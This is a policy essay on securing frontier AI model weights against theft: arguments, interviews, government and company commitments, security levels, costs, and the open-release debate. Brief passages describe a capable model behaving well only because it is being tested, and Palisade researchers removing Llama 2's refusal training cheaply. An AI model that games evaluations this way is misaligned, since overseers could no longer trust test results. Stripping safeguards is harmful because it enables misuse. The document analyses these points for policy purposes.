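Misuse is the simplest case, because a company can cut off a customer who misuses its model but not a thief. A thief without bad intentions may still cause misalignment by retraining a carefully trained model for a new purpose and undoing the original work without noticing. Theft also threatens one way Karnofsky hoped people might solve alignment. Once AI systems are roughly as capable as human researchers, a developer could set huge numbers of them to work on the problem and perhaps get thousands of years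 of research done in a few months. A thief with the same model could use those months to build something more powerful.

The third case is a race between states. Karnofsky said he would still work full time on AI even if every system did exactly what people wanted, partly because whoever led the race, or was least cautious, might gain enormous power. A developer that expects to stay ahead can take time to test its models, but it can't expect to stay ahead if a rival can steal each new one.

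Karnofsky thought AI would be dangerous even if it only matched the most capable humans, because anyone with the weights and enough chips could run many copies of it. People who doubt that AI will become much smarter than humans can therefore accept this part of his case.

The argument also depends on trusting the model's owner. Karnofsky wanted people with good values to control more of the powerful systems, but security keeps a model with its current owner, whatever that owner's values are. Someone who mainly fears that an AI company or their own government will abuse its power gains much less from security.

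In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue that commercial models learn from personal data, which armies can use for surveillance and for choosing targets. Guarding the weights would do little to prevent this, because even a perfectly guarded model contains that data, and its owner can sell access to an army. They also call hiding weights a futile way to control what models can do, since attackers can extract training data or imitate a model just by sending it questions.

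Their target is the idea of limiting the publication of weights, but the point about imitation applies to theft as well. Its force depends on how good the imitations are. Suppose that a rival has a 30% chance of stealing a model and, independently, a 20% chance of imitating it well enough. The chance that the rival gets the model's abilities is

1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%.

Perfect security would help considerably, cutting this to 20%. But if the chance of a good enough imitation were 90%, perfect security would only cut the total from 93% to 90%.

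Even a reader who shares all of Karnofsky's fears cannot infer from his observation that security should come first. Suppose that there is a 50% chance of theft, and that the future goes well 40% of the time without theft and 4% of the time with it. The chance of a good future is

0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 4% = 22%,

and 91% of the good futures involve no theft. Cutting the chance of theft to 30% raises the chance of a good future to 29.2%, a gain of 7.2 percentage points. Now take a pessimist about alignment, who puts the two figures at 10% and 1%. It is still true that 91% of good futures involve no theft, but the same improvement in security raises the chance of a good future only from 5.5% to 7.3%. The two people could agree completely with Karnofsky's remark and still value security very differently.

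### Partial success still helps

Karnofsky had argued in his playbook that imperfect protection could delay a theft by months. Wiblin tested this with an extreme case, in which perhaps the greatest computer security effort in history would raise the cost of stealing a model to a billion dollars, a sum China could easily afford.

Karnofsky replied that money was not the only obstacle. If a theft is really hard, the thieves may bungle it several times, and the delay might be long enough for the stolen model not to matter. Suppose that each attempt takes three months and has a 30% chance of success. A state that makes one attempt at a time will need

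3 ÷ 0.3 = 10 months

on average, and there is a 49% chance that it will still have nothing after six months. A billion dollars can buy more teams, though. If three teams work at once and independently, the chance that they all fail for six months is

0.7⁶ = 12%.

Delay alone is weak protection against a rich attacker, unless a failed attempt alerts the defenders. The monitoring system that Karnofsky hoped would punish theft did not exist in 2023, but companies could already improve their chances of noticing a thief. Nova DasSarma, who worked on security at Anthropic, suggested keeping old copies of a model in encrypted storage that takes hours to open and sets off an alarm if somebody tries to open it.

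The value of delaying a theft also depends on what the thief wants. Sella Nevo, who worked on RAND's study of weight security, pointed out in an extract reprinted by 80,000 Hours that a stolen model's age matters in a contest between countries, although the theft might still save the thief years. Nevo worried more about someone using a model to do something terrible. A model that can help with that remains dangerous after its maker has built a better one. Karnofsky's hope that the company would have moved on by the time of the theft is therefore more reassuring about races than about misuse, where delay helps mainly if people use the time to prepare defences.

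Wiblin also suggested that better security might give false comfort. Karnofsky thought the opposite was more likely, since a large team of good security people would keep telling everyone that the model was not safe. In 2023, by contrast, people were mostly confused about how hard the models were to protect. Karnofsky's answer assumes that executives listen to their security staff and that the staff can speak freely.

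Wiblin then suggested that if companies cannot secure their models, perhaps they should not train them, or should train them inside the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency. Karnofsky did not see how either alternative made sense. If the NSA can be secure, a company can probably find out what the agency does differently and copy it, though this would take a lot of effort and many more security staff. But an AI company also has to serve millions of customers, which makes its systems harder to close off.

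He said that not training the models was hardly a plan unless the whole world agreed to it forever, but this overlooks the value of delay. If the leading developer holds back, the most dangerous model won't exist until someone else can build it, and a delay of months is what Karnofsky valued in security. DasSarma took the suggestion more seriously. She said the difficulty of securing such models was one reason not to train them, but she expected other people to build them anyway, so she wanted to develop defences.

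### Groups that disagree can all accept it

Later in 2023, Wiblin asked Tantum Collins, who had worked at DeepMind and in the White House's science office, which policies might appeal to several camps at once. In 80,000 Hours' *Tantum Collins on what he’s learned as an AI policy insider*, Wiblin imagined a policy that three out of ten groups would like and the other seven would consider neutral at worst. The three groups could get it adopted and then work on something that helped the others.

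He had heard cybersecurity suggested as a candidate. People in national security want to keep dangerous technology from terrorists and hostile states, and people worried about extinction have similar reasons to support cybersecurity. He guessed that most others would find it "really good or at worst neutral", and thought a broad coalition might support requiring extremely high security for frontier models. Collins agreed.

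This was a judgement by two well-informed people, neither of whom cited a survey or a statement from any of the groups. The compilation later presented security as a rare issue that unites everyone, but it sounded less rare in the conversation. The two men also discussed interpretability (research on how models work inside), alignment research and ways of training models on private data without exposing it. Wiblin knew of nobody who really objected to alignment research either, though he thought some people might consider it a waste.

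Collins later said the camps clash partly because some measures that people worried about extinction favor for their security benefits can make a society less open and competitive. Those people may prefer a few developers working closely with the government, while someone less worried may want small firms and academics to have access to the best models. Wiblin thought cybersecurity might be one case where the two sides did not have to fight.

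AI-ethics writers focus on harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the power of large companies, and their published views support only the weaker half of Wiblin's guess. Accountable Tech's *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023), published with the AI Now Institute and the privacy group EPIC, asks the US government to enforce existing laws, set firm, simple rules, and make companies prove their systems are not harmful. In computer security, "zero trust" means checking every request, even one from inside the network, but here it means not trusting the companies. The framework never mentions protecting their models from theft.

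One of its requests, to give independent auditors full access to companies' data and APIs, could make security a little harder because it would add people whom a thief could trick or bribe. The conflict seems manageable, since API access does not include the weights.

Other critics said just as little about theft. In Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech’s voluntary AI safety commitments* (2023), Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said the promises that seven companies had made to the White House that July had no teeth, and she suspected that parts of them came from hype about AGI. Her examples were about models that use tools or copy themselves, and she did not mention the promise to protect weights. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, a reply to the letter calling for a pause, calls for regulation that focuses on transparency, accountability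 and preventing exploitative labour.

None of these writers opposed or asked for protecting models from theft. They may have considered it neutral or not thought about it. Khlaaf and colleagues come closest to objecting, because they think policymakers' focus on weights has drawn attention away from more important problems.

The evidence about national-security officials is better, though it comes from 2026. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, presents the main results of an American survey in which over half of the respondents put the risk of catastrophe from losing control of AI at or above the level they considered acceptable. Many people in national security therefore share a fear usually associated with AI safety, but Mauro reports no question about the theft of models.

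### Companies already want to protect their property

When an AI company presents a decision as good for humanity, Karnofsky often asks himself whether commercial motives could justify the same decision. He gave the example of training a model to avoid toxic language and erratic behaviour, which customers want anyway and which may do little to reduce the largest risks.

Security passes this test up to a point. Take the company from the earlier example, which would bear $500 million of the $5.5 billion cost of a theft. Suppose that it can improve its security in three steps, with invented costs and effects:

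| Step | Cost | Chance of theft | Benefit to the company | Benefit to everyone, including the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong passwords, staff training, limits on access | $5 million | from 10% to 5% | $25 million | $275 million |
| Round-the-clock monitoring, specialised hardware | $20 million | from 5% to 3% | $10 million | $110 million |
| Isolated buildings, heavily screened staff | $60 million | from 3% to 1% | $10 million | $110 million |

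The benefits to the world justify all three steps, but only the first is in the company's own interest. An executive who agrees that AI companies should have strong security may be thinking of the first step, while the strategist who asked for strong security was thinking of the third.

The companies' promises to the White House fit this reading. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), reports that they agreed to treat model weights as core intellectual property, which is also in their shareholders' interest. According to the National Law Review, industry leaders observed that the commitments matched strategies the companies were already using.

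Security against states is different, because a firm that cares only about profit is unlikely to choose the measures needed. Karnofsky told Wiblin that governments should arguably make companies treat all their models as top-secret information, which would mean cutting networks off from the outside world and taking other very painful measures. DasSarma described a no-click attack on iPhones in which the attackers hid a working computer inside the code that decompresses an image. She said the defence was to give phones access to nothing, or not to have phones.

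Nick Joseph of Anthropic also described a trade-off between security and productivity, giving the extreme example of a model that only one person can access. Anthropic's policy requires it to protect its models adequately before it trains more dangerous ones. Joseph said this policy had tied the company's commercial success to its safety measures. If so, expensive security can still make commercial sense, because the company cannot sell its next model without it.

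But Anthropic wrote that rule itself and could change it. Wiblin suggested to Joseph that if less careful rivals kept going for months or years, Anthropic would have to take the risk or become irrelevant. Joseph agreed that this could happen and called it another way a company can fail. He hoped that by then the danger would be obvious enough to make the case for a pause much clearer.

Public opinion can also change what is profitable. Karnofsky noted that companies may behave responsibly to get good publicity or attract staff. He still considered this encouraging, because it meant enough people cared about the risks to make caution profitable.

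### The field is mature, but short of people

Karnofsky told Wiblin that security had an advantage over his other priorities because people could learn it elsewhere and then apply it to AI. Some of the work would be research on new methods, but much of it would be getting companies to do what everyone already knew they should do.

A newcomer can also borrow cryptographers' way of thinking. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works with cryptographers on screening orders for synthetic DNA, said that they start by assuming an adversary who is cleverer and richer than they are, has technology from the future and has already studied their defences. People in biosecurity were still arguing about whether to require screening at all.

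The same experts admit the limits of their field. DasSarma more or less agreed with Wiblin that nobody could reliably stop a well-funded attacker willing to put enough people on the job. Nevo said that outsiders can get into an organisation's network by dropping USB sticks in its car park and waiting for someone to plug one in, and that this had happened several times at American nuclear sites. The people who run those sites have had decades to learn, and they know what they are guarding. Wiblin similarly said that laboratories handling dangerous germs still have accidents even though they can study how each disease spreads, whereas AI companies have to plan for models that do not exist yet.

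Security experts were also hard to hire. Karnofsky said he had never seen a hiring nightmare like Open Philanthropy's search for one. When he asked a security professional to look out for candidates, the person laughed and explained that everyone asked for that, and that all the good people already had well-paid, exciting jobs in which they barely had to work.

Information security can be a mature field and still have a shortage of experts, because every industry needs them. Its established standards and methods make the request sound reasonable, because a company can see what it would involve, but they do not make it easy to carry out. If AI companies hire experts away from hospitals or power stations, those places become less secure.

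Karnofsky wondered whether effective altruists had made a mistake by not pressing for better information security over the previous ten years. He imagined a world where they had, with many worried people on the companies' security teams and only a few working on alignment. He was not sure whether that world would be better than the real one, and thought a more even balance would probably be better than either.

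### The same premises applied to tests, licences and pauses

The argument explains why few people objected to requests for security only if it works less well for requests that met more resistance. The table shows how well it works for three other requests.

| Premise | Security | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Licensing | A pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps whatever the danger | Mostly, if the owner is trustworthy | Yes, if tests can detect it | Depends on the conditions | Only for future models |
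| Partial success helps | Yes, more for races than for misuse | Yes, unless the results mislead | Disputed | Disputed |
| Divided groups accept it | Few objections, much silence | Largely | No | No |
| Companies want it anyway | At the basic level | Partly | Some do | No |
| Mature field | Yes, but short of staff | No | In other industries | No |

Testing addresses as wide a range of AI risks as security does. Karnofsky argued that people worried about any risk from AI should want developers to measure it before deploying a system, and he said that all four moves in his playbook helped with risks other than misalignment. But a poor test can mislead in a way that poor security usually doesn't, since a capable model might behave well because it is being tested. Karnofsky compared this to a government that polls its people about whether they are plotting a coup and relaxes when nobody says yes.

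AI-ethics writers commented more on testing than on theft. According to AI Now Institute's *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing*, the institute's director, Amba Kak, praised commitments to test models before release but warned against entrenching a handful of private actors. Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, told Tech Brew that the companies wanted to help write the test that others would use to grade them. Both objected to who runs the tests and would probably welcome tests run by someone else.

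Companies have a commercial reason to find embarrassing faults before customers do, but less reason to let a test block a profitable product. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* points out that the White House commitments did not explicitly say how test results would affect release decisions. Testing methods were also immature. Karnofsky said in July 2023 that there were no great tests for dangerous systems yet, and Collins knew of no widely accepted set of safety benchmarks that was close to comprehensive.

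Licensing met much more resistance, although Karnofsky had warmed to it by then. He still wanted governments to avoid committing to particular rules, but his two favourite policies were export controls and licences for very large training runs. A government could begin by requiring little more than registration and add conditions as it learned more. If he had to attach one condition immediately, he would choose a minimum standard of security.

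AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* argues that malicious developers would ignore the requirement, and that training soon becomes too cheap to police. Between 2012 and 2019 the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44. At that rate, a $100 million model would cost about $2.3 million seven years later. Falcon, one of the most capable open models of the time, took 384 chips and 60 days, or

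384 × 60 × 24 = 552,960 chip-hours.

At the lowest rental price cited, $1.44 an hour, that comes to about $800,000.

The essay concludes that licensing would cause a delay of a few years at most. Karnofsky could accept that estimate and still consider the delay worthwhile, since he thought even months could matter a great deal. The disagreement is partly about how fast AI will change the world, so it should affect views on security too. Someone who sees little value in a delay of a few years should also see little value in making a theft take ten months instead of one. But hardly anyone used this argument against security, probably because guarding a server room doesn't threaten anyone else's right to build a model.

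Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Congress for a licensing agency and that Microsoft's president soon said something similar. Critics were suspicious because licences could protect large firms from new competitors. Companies also have a commercial interest in preventing theft, but that interest looks much less suspect.

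Governments have long experience of licensing, but Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* gives reasons to doubt that drug approval is a good model for frontier AI. Accountable Tech's framework, which uses the same comparison, notes that only about a tenth of the drugs that enter clinical trials win approval. AI companies that welcome licensing may not expect such a high failure rate.

A pause does worst. It could delay dangers from future models but would leave existing systems in use, which is why the DAIR statement objected to the pause letter's framing. If only some developers pause, the others have time to catch up. A pause also asks companies to give up the work that earns them money, and there was no established way to check that everyone had stopped. The proposal was controversial but still had many supporters. Goudarzi (2023) reports that more than 1,000 researchers and technology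 leaders signed the letter.

### Which premises the evidence supports

The premise with the strongest evidence is that companies had their own interest in basic security. They described model weights as property, and their promises apparently matched what they were already doing. The 2023 survey fits this premise, since incident response plans drew more support than military-grade security. The few respondents who opposed military-grade security apparently worked at AI companies.

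The argument for partial protection relies more on reasoning than on observation, because there was no public record of states trying and failing to steal frontier weights. The reasoning is good when defenders can detect failed attempts, but weaker when a well-funded attacker can keep trying undetected. The claim that security helps against every danger is true for people who fear what a model could do in the wrong hands, but not for people who fear its current owner or object to what the model contains.

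One premise is that better information security benefits groups that otherwise disagree. The record shows only that these groups did not oppose it. AI-ethics writers did not object to the request, but they did not include it among their own. Another premise is that information security is a mature field. Its methods are mature, but staff were too scarce for companies to make full use of them.

The survey also roughly indicates which premises mattered to its respondents. They supported tests for dangerous capabilities even more strongly than security, although the tests were far less mature and companies had less commercial reason to be bound by them, so neither maturity nor commercial interest can have been necessary for their support. They probably cared more about how many dangers a practice would help with, as one would expect of people chosen for their knowledge of AI safety and governance.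 Maturity and commercial interest may have mattered more to company executives and to outsiders like Cowen, who had less reason to fear those dangers.

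## What companies and governments accepted, and where agreement ended

What companies and governments adopted is a stronger test of how uncontroversial the security request was than survey answers are, because companies and governments face consequences for the promises they sign and the rules they issue. Between July and October 2023, 15 AI companies, the US president and the British government signed or issued texts about protecting model weights. None of these texts set a minimum level of protection that would stop a capable thief.

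American officials had their own worries, so the strategists' lists may not have caused any of this. According to GovAI, Paul Nakasone, then head of the NSA, had warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models, and the government had already briefed the companies on cybersecurity.

### What the companies promised

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments, which appear in full in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The third was to invest in safeguards "to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". In practice, each company agreed to:

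- treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property;
- give access only to people whose jobs require it;
- run a robust programme for detecting insider threats;
- keep the weights in an "appropriately secure environment" to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release".

The companies' insider-threat programmes had to be consistent with the protection they gave their most valuable trade secrets, so each company's existing practices set the standard. A company that protected its trade secrets poorly could meet the commitment by protecting its model weights equally poorly. The companies did not promise to stop any particular kind of attacker. Karnofsky had asked for more security than commercial incentives would produce, but the commitment required roughly that level.

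The promise also covered few models. In July it applied only to models more powerful than any already released, and the White House gave GPT-4 as an example of a released model. Under a literal reading, OpenAI could have left GPT-4's weights poorly guarded without breaking its promise, and another company's next model would not have been covered if it only matched GPT-4. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. This covered new models from companies behind the frontier, but still left out the models they already had.

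The word "unreleased" mattered most to developers that favoured open release. A company that promised to prevent "unsanctioned" release could still choose to release its weights. *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), a summary by the law firm Jones Day, describes an agreement to release weights only when intended, not to keep them secret.

Meta could therefore sign in the same month that it offered the weights of its Llama 2 model for download. In an October statement for a British summit, Meta (2023) promised to treat its unreleased frontier weights as core intellectual property and defended publishing other weights. It said it had joined because the commitments reflected things it had been building into its products for years. Stability AI, also known for publishing weights, signed in September.

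The wording let such companies sign without changing course, but it is uncertain whether anyone chose it for that purpose. Meta mentioned that leading AI companies had contributed to the text, so it may have been a deliberate compromise. Or it may only reflect the fact that a file anyone can download doesn't need guarding.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that the signatories had kept their promises. By then there were 16, since Apple had joined in 2024. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests, three of them about weights, and gave credit only for what a company had itself published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53% overall and 17% for the security of weights, the commitment on which they found distinctively poor performance. With 16 companies and three tests,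 17% means

0.17 × 48 ≈ 8 points.

Eleven companies, including Meta, scored zero. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI therefore earned all eight points between them, out of a possible 15.

These scores measure disclosure rather than security. The companies had never promised to publish details of their defences, and they may have had good reasons not to. Some of the 11 do not mainly develop models. Meta's October 2023 statement mentioned physically secured computers and programmes for detecting insider threats, but the company still scored zero, presumably because the description was too general or the researchers did not find it. The results are strong evidence that outsiders could not tell whether companies had kept the promise, but only weak evidence that companies had broken it. Wang and colleagues noted that nobody had created a way to monitor the promise, and they recommended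 that future commitments specify what counts as success and require companies to report on it.

### Reporting in Washington and a menu in London

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 was legally binding, but it required companies to report on their security rather than to improve it. Under section 4.2, printed in the Federal Register (2023), the Secretary of Commerce had to make developers of the most powerful models disclose:

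- their training activities, and how they protected training against sophisticated threats;
- who owned and possessed the weights, and what physical and cyber measures protected them;
- how the models had performed in tests by people trying to make them misbehave.

A company with weak security could comply by accurately reporting that its security was weak. The duty initially covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach the main threshold for models in

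10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds,

or about 12 days. A cluster a tenth of that size could do it in about four months without its owner having to report the cluster, although the developer would still have to report the training run.

This was much closer to a register of large training runs than to a security standard. The president had adopted the less popular of the two requests, since respondents to the 2023 survey had supported registration less than military-grade security. The reason was probably legal. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which the government already used to collect information from industry, whereas a general duty to meet security standards would probably have needed a new law.

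In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a detailed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, ending the legal duty it had imposed. He did not undo the companies' voluntary commitments, which carried no penalties.

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published on 27 October, went into much more detail. It described nine processes, in no order of importance, one of which was security. The security section contained eight groups of practices, including checking suppliers, planning responses to attacks, screening staff according to their roles, and making the board responsible for security. This breadth matches Muehlhauser's request for cyber, physical and personnel security. But the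 document imposed no duties, and the government stressed that it was not "suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies" and that companies were best placed to decide what applied to them.

Two of the UK government's ideas went further than the American texts. First, it said that merely possessing some models may be dangerous, because the developer may be unable to prevent theft. A company might therefore need stronger security before its own staff use a model, and should be ready to pause if the agreed safeguards are missing. Second, because outside testers create a risk of theft if they download a model, it suggested that, unless security was adequate, they use an interface that prevents copying but still lets them retrain the model. This would reduce the conflict between audits and security, though building such an interface takes work.

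Britain had also asked companies to publish their safety policies before the summit. In response, OpenAI repeated the White House phrase about "proprietary and unreleased" weights and described a $1 million grant programme for AI-powered cybersecurity. The grants might help defenders generally, but they don't show how well OpenAI guarded its own models.

### How strict security should be

Everyone who accepted these texts could imagine a different thief. Jeffrey Ladish, who had left Anthropic and now ran the nonprofit Palisade Research, explained how much this matters in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. The talk used five security levels drawn from RAND's work:

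| Level | Protects against |
|---|---|
| 1 | Random attempts by individuals |
| 2 | Most opportunistic attacks, such as ransomware |
| 3 | Well-resourced groups that are not states, such as Lapsus$ |
| 4 | Moderately resourced attacks by states |
| 5 | The most capable states when the company is a top target |

Ladish guessed that most AI companies were between security levels 2 and 3 and thought they needed level 5. Commercial incentives might take them to level 3, and some to level 4, but probably no further. An executive content with level 3 and a strategist who wants level 5 can both sign a promise to invest in security if it doesn't specify a level.

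Companies later accepted that the level of security should rise as models become more dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that every policy it studied committed developers to protecting the weights of more dangerous models from increasingly sophisticated attackers. But the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) found that companies used different tests of danger, thresholds for tightening security and technical standards.

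The European Union has gone furthest in setting minimum security requirements. Its AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and for the physical infrastructure they depend on. A July 2025 code of practice gives developers one way to comply. Signatories must name the attackers they intend to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outside groups. This minimum is close to level 3, and a company can aim higher. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, citing legal uncertainty, but the Act applies either way. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

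California requires less. Under SB 53, its law of September 2025, large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they secure "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfers. Each developer chooses how strict its framework is, but the state can seek up to $1 million per violation if the developer breaks it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups SB 53 with the New York and Illinois laws as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

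The size of the penalty matters. In an earlier example, isolated buildings and heavily screened staff cost $60 million and saved the company only $10 million, so a company following its own interest would not pay for them. A single $1 million fine would not change that decision. A fine of 3% of turnover might, since it would be $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. But the Californian company could avoid a fine more easily by promising less.

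The US federal government has preferred helping AI developers with security to imposing requirements on them. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration recommended that defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies work with developers to protect their innovations from hackers and insiders. This matches the "low-downside" half of what Karnofsky had asked of governments, but leaves out the enforcement he also wanted. Trump's order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), made it national policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but did not require developers to secure their weights. Its specific security conditions for frontier models are in a section on the access that companies may voluntarily give the government, and the order bars using that section to create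 a mandatory licensing system.

Security has kept its standing through a change of president better than alignment has. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes an apparent shift in federal attention from AI safety to AI security. However, most of the June 2026 order concerns defending government systems, hospitals, banks and other infrastructure, which someone could support without having a view on who should have access to servers holding model weights.

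| Text | Ask adopted | Strictness | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Protect unreleased weights | Comparable to the company's best-kept secrets | None |
| US executive order, 2023 | Report on how weights are protected | No minimum | Legal duty to report; order rescinded in 2025 |
| UK paper, 2023 | Cyber, physical and personnel security | Proportionate to the risk | None |
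| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | Government help for developers | No level set | None |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Protect weights until publication or deletion | At least insiders and non-state groups | Fines under the AI Act |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Publish and follow a plan for unreleased weights | Chosen by the company | Up to $1 million per violation |
| US executive order, 2026 | Protect intellectual property from theft, as general policy | No level set | None |

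Three bills before the US Congress in December 2026 might change this, but their sponsors have concentrated on testing. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They differ mainly in how the regulator would work:

- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
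- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced it in November.
- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Its sponsors' summary of the July version, as reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), listed risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports.

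These main provisions do not include a duty to protect model weights. A regulator could still require good security before approving a model, as Anderljung and colleagues proposed in 2023, but approval just before release would come too late to protect the model during training.

Some safety groups have also put other demands first. On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations, including the Future of Life Institute, wrote to Senate leaders that a federal law should at least include binding government standards, mandatory independent evaluations, and freedom for states to go further. They also named whistleblower protections and child safety requirements for chatbots as worth attention, but did not mention the theft of model weights. Binding standards could include security, so the groups may have taken it for granted. Still, they had to leave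 some demands out to keep to a minimum, a constraint that did not apply to the 2023 lists.

### Who pays, in money and in slower research

None of the 2023 texts came with a budget for strict security, so the cost fell on the companies, which paid for some of it. Ladish recalled that Anthropic's security team was two people working part time in 2022, and that by early 2024 it had a few dozen people and expected to double. But he guessed, with little confidence, that level 5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, and said the necessary research might take five years.

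A third of the budget would be a serious handicap for a company that paid it alone. Suppose that two rivals each have $3 billion a year and that progress is proportional to what they spend on research. One spends $1 billion on security and has $2 billion left. Work that takes its rival 12 months now takes it

12 × 3 ÷ 2 = 18 months.

If a rule requires two competing companies to adopt strict security, neither falls behind the other, but both need 18 months for work that a foreign company outside the rule can still finish in 12. Because a six-month delay is so long, the few respondents who objected to strict security in the 2023 survey, all apparently from AI companies, deserve more attention than their number suggests.

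Mitch and colleagues take the cost seriously. Their work drew on gifts from Open Philanthropy, among other funds, though RAND's donors have no influence over its findings. They interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity in early 2025, and studied how the United States enforces security in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They then compared four ways of governing AI security:

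| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government sets and enforces standards | High, including against states | High | High |
| Developers must meet standards to sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| An industry body certifies companies | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Companies regulate themselves, with government help | Low | Low | Low |

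Only the first approach was designed to deliver what the strategists had asked for, and it is also the most expensive for industry. It would need an act of Congress and a new institute, with inspections, government attempts to break in, and the power to fine companies or suspend their operations. Mitch and colleagues warned that strict rules could keep small firms out of the market, slow even rich developers and help competitors in countries such as China. The last warning is somewhat weaker if the foreign competitor is also the likely thief, since an American company gains little by developing a model faster if its rival can copy it.

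Governments can cover part of the cost of security. Mitch and colleagues suggested that the government share intelligence about attackers with AI companies, give them more access to its own teams of testers, and open its staff-vetting programmes to them. Ladish also favoured a public-private partnership. Researchers still lose time, however, when they can no longer move a model freely between machines.

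Mitch and colleagues did not choose between the four approaches. They thought the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous policymakers believe AI to be and on whether market incentives are enough. Someone who expects AI to cause catastrophes comparable to nuclear accidents can accept a heavy burden, but certification or voluntary help will appeal more to someone expecting ordinary commercial harms. The industry was also divided on how dangerous AI is. The report cites Meta's chief AI scientist, who called fears of societal threats from advanced AI "preposterously ridiculous".

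### Whether powerful weights should be secret

Supporters of open release argued that developers should often choose to publish their model files, not that they should leave them unguarded. In its October 2023 statement, Meta said that thousands of outside contributors can find and fix a system's flaws faster than one company can, and that researchers, academics and civil groups can check whether a model works as society expects. It pointed to more than a thousand models and software frameworks it had released over a decade. It also accepted that "not every model or technology is appropriate for open source licences".

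In a submission to the US government the following March, Meta (2024) added economic reasons, arguing that openness speeds up innovation and expands the market as well as making products safer. Howard warned in 2023 that strict licensing would concentrate power, and secrecy would do the same by leaving the best models with a few companies.

The argument about finding flaws is strongest for ordinary software, where users can install a corrected version. A developer can publish a corrected model too, but cannot withdraw the old one. Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction* quotes two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who wrote to Meta's chief executive about LLaMA that such models, "once released to the public, will always be available to bad actors".

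Meta relied partly on a licence that prohibited harmful uses, and on training Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests. The licence is hard to enforce against someone running the model privately, and the journalist at Transformer could find no public case of Meta enforcing its policies. Ladish reported that Palisade's researchers undid the training for a few hundred dollars. When Britain asked companies how they monitored misuse after release, Meta referred the government to its answer about reporting flaws, which described how other people could send in complaints.

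Neither side's argument settles the matter for every model. Llama 2 was well behind the frontier, and Meta reported that its tests for help with weapons had found only marginal problems, which it had dealt with. Publishing such a model may do more good than harm, and the same company could reasonably withhold a more dangerous one. The UK government took this middle position in a 2023 paper. It warned that nobody can recall a published model and that users can remove its safeguards, but said the benefits for researchers, including those working on safety, might sometimes outweigh the risks. It advised developers to try small or reversible releases before irreversible ones.

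Later lawmakers have mostly let developers choose whether to release their weights. Like the 2023 promise, SB 53 covers only unreleased weights. The EU code's duty to protect a model's weights ends when the developer publishes them. In the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration encouraged open models and considered the choice between open and closed release to be the developer's, though it also wanted agencies to help companies protect their secrets. The Biden administration's January 2025 export rule imposed what Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* calls first-of-their-kind restrictions on exporting weights, but these covered only certain closed models, according to BTW Media's *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls*. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, as Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues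 New Guidance* (2025) reports.

Meta now treats open release as one option among several. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* requires staff to state at the planning stage whether they expect to keep a model internal, deploy it in a limited or controlled way, or release it as a closed or open model.

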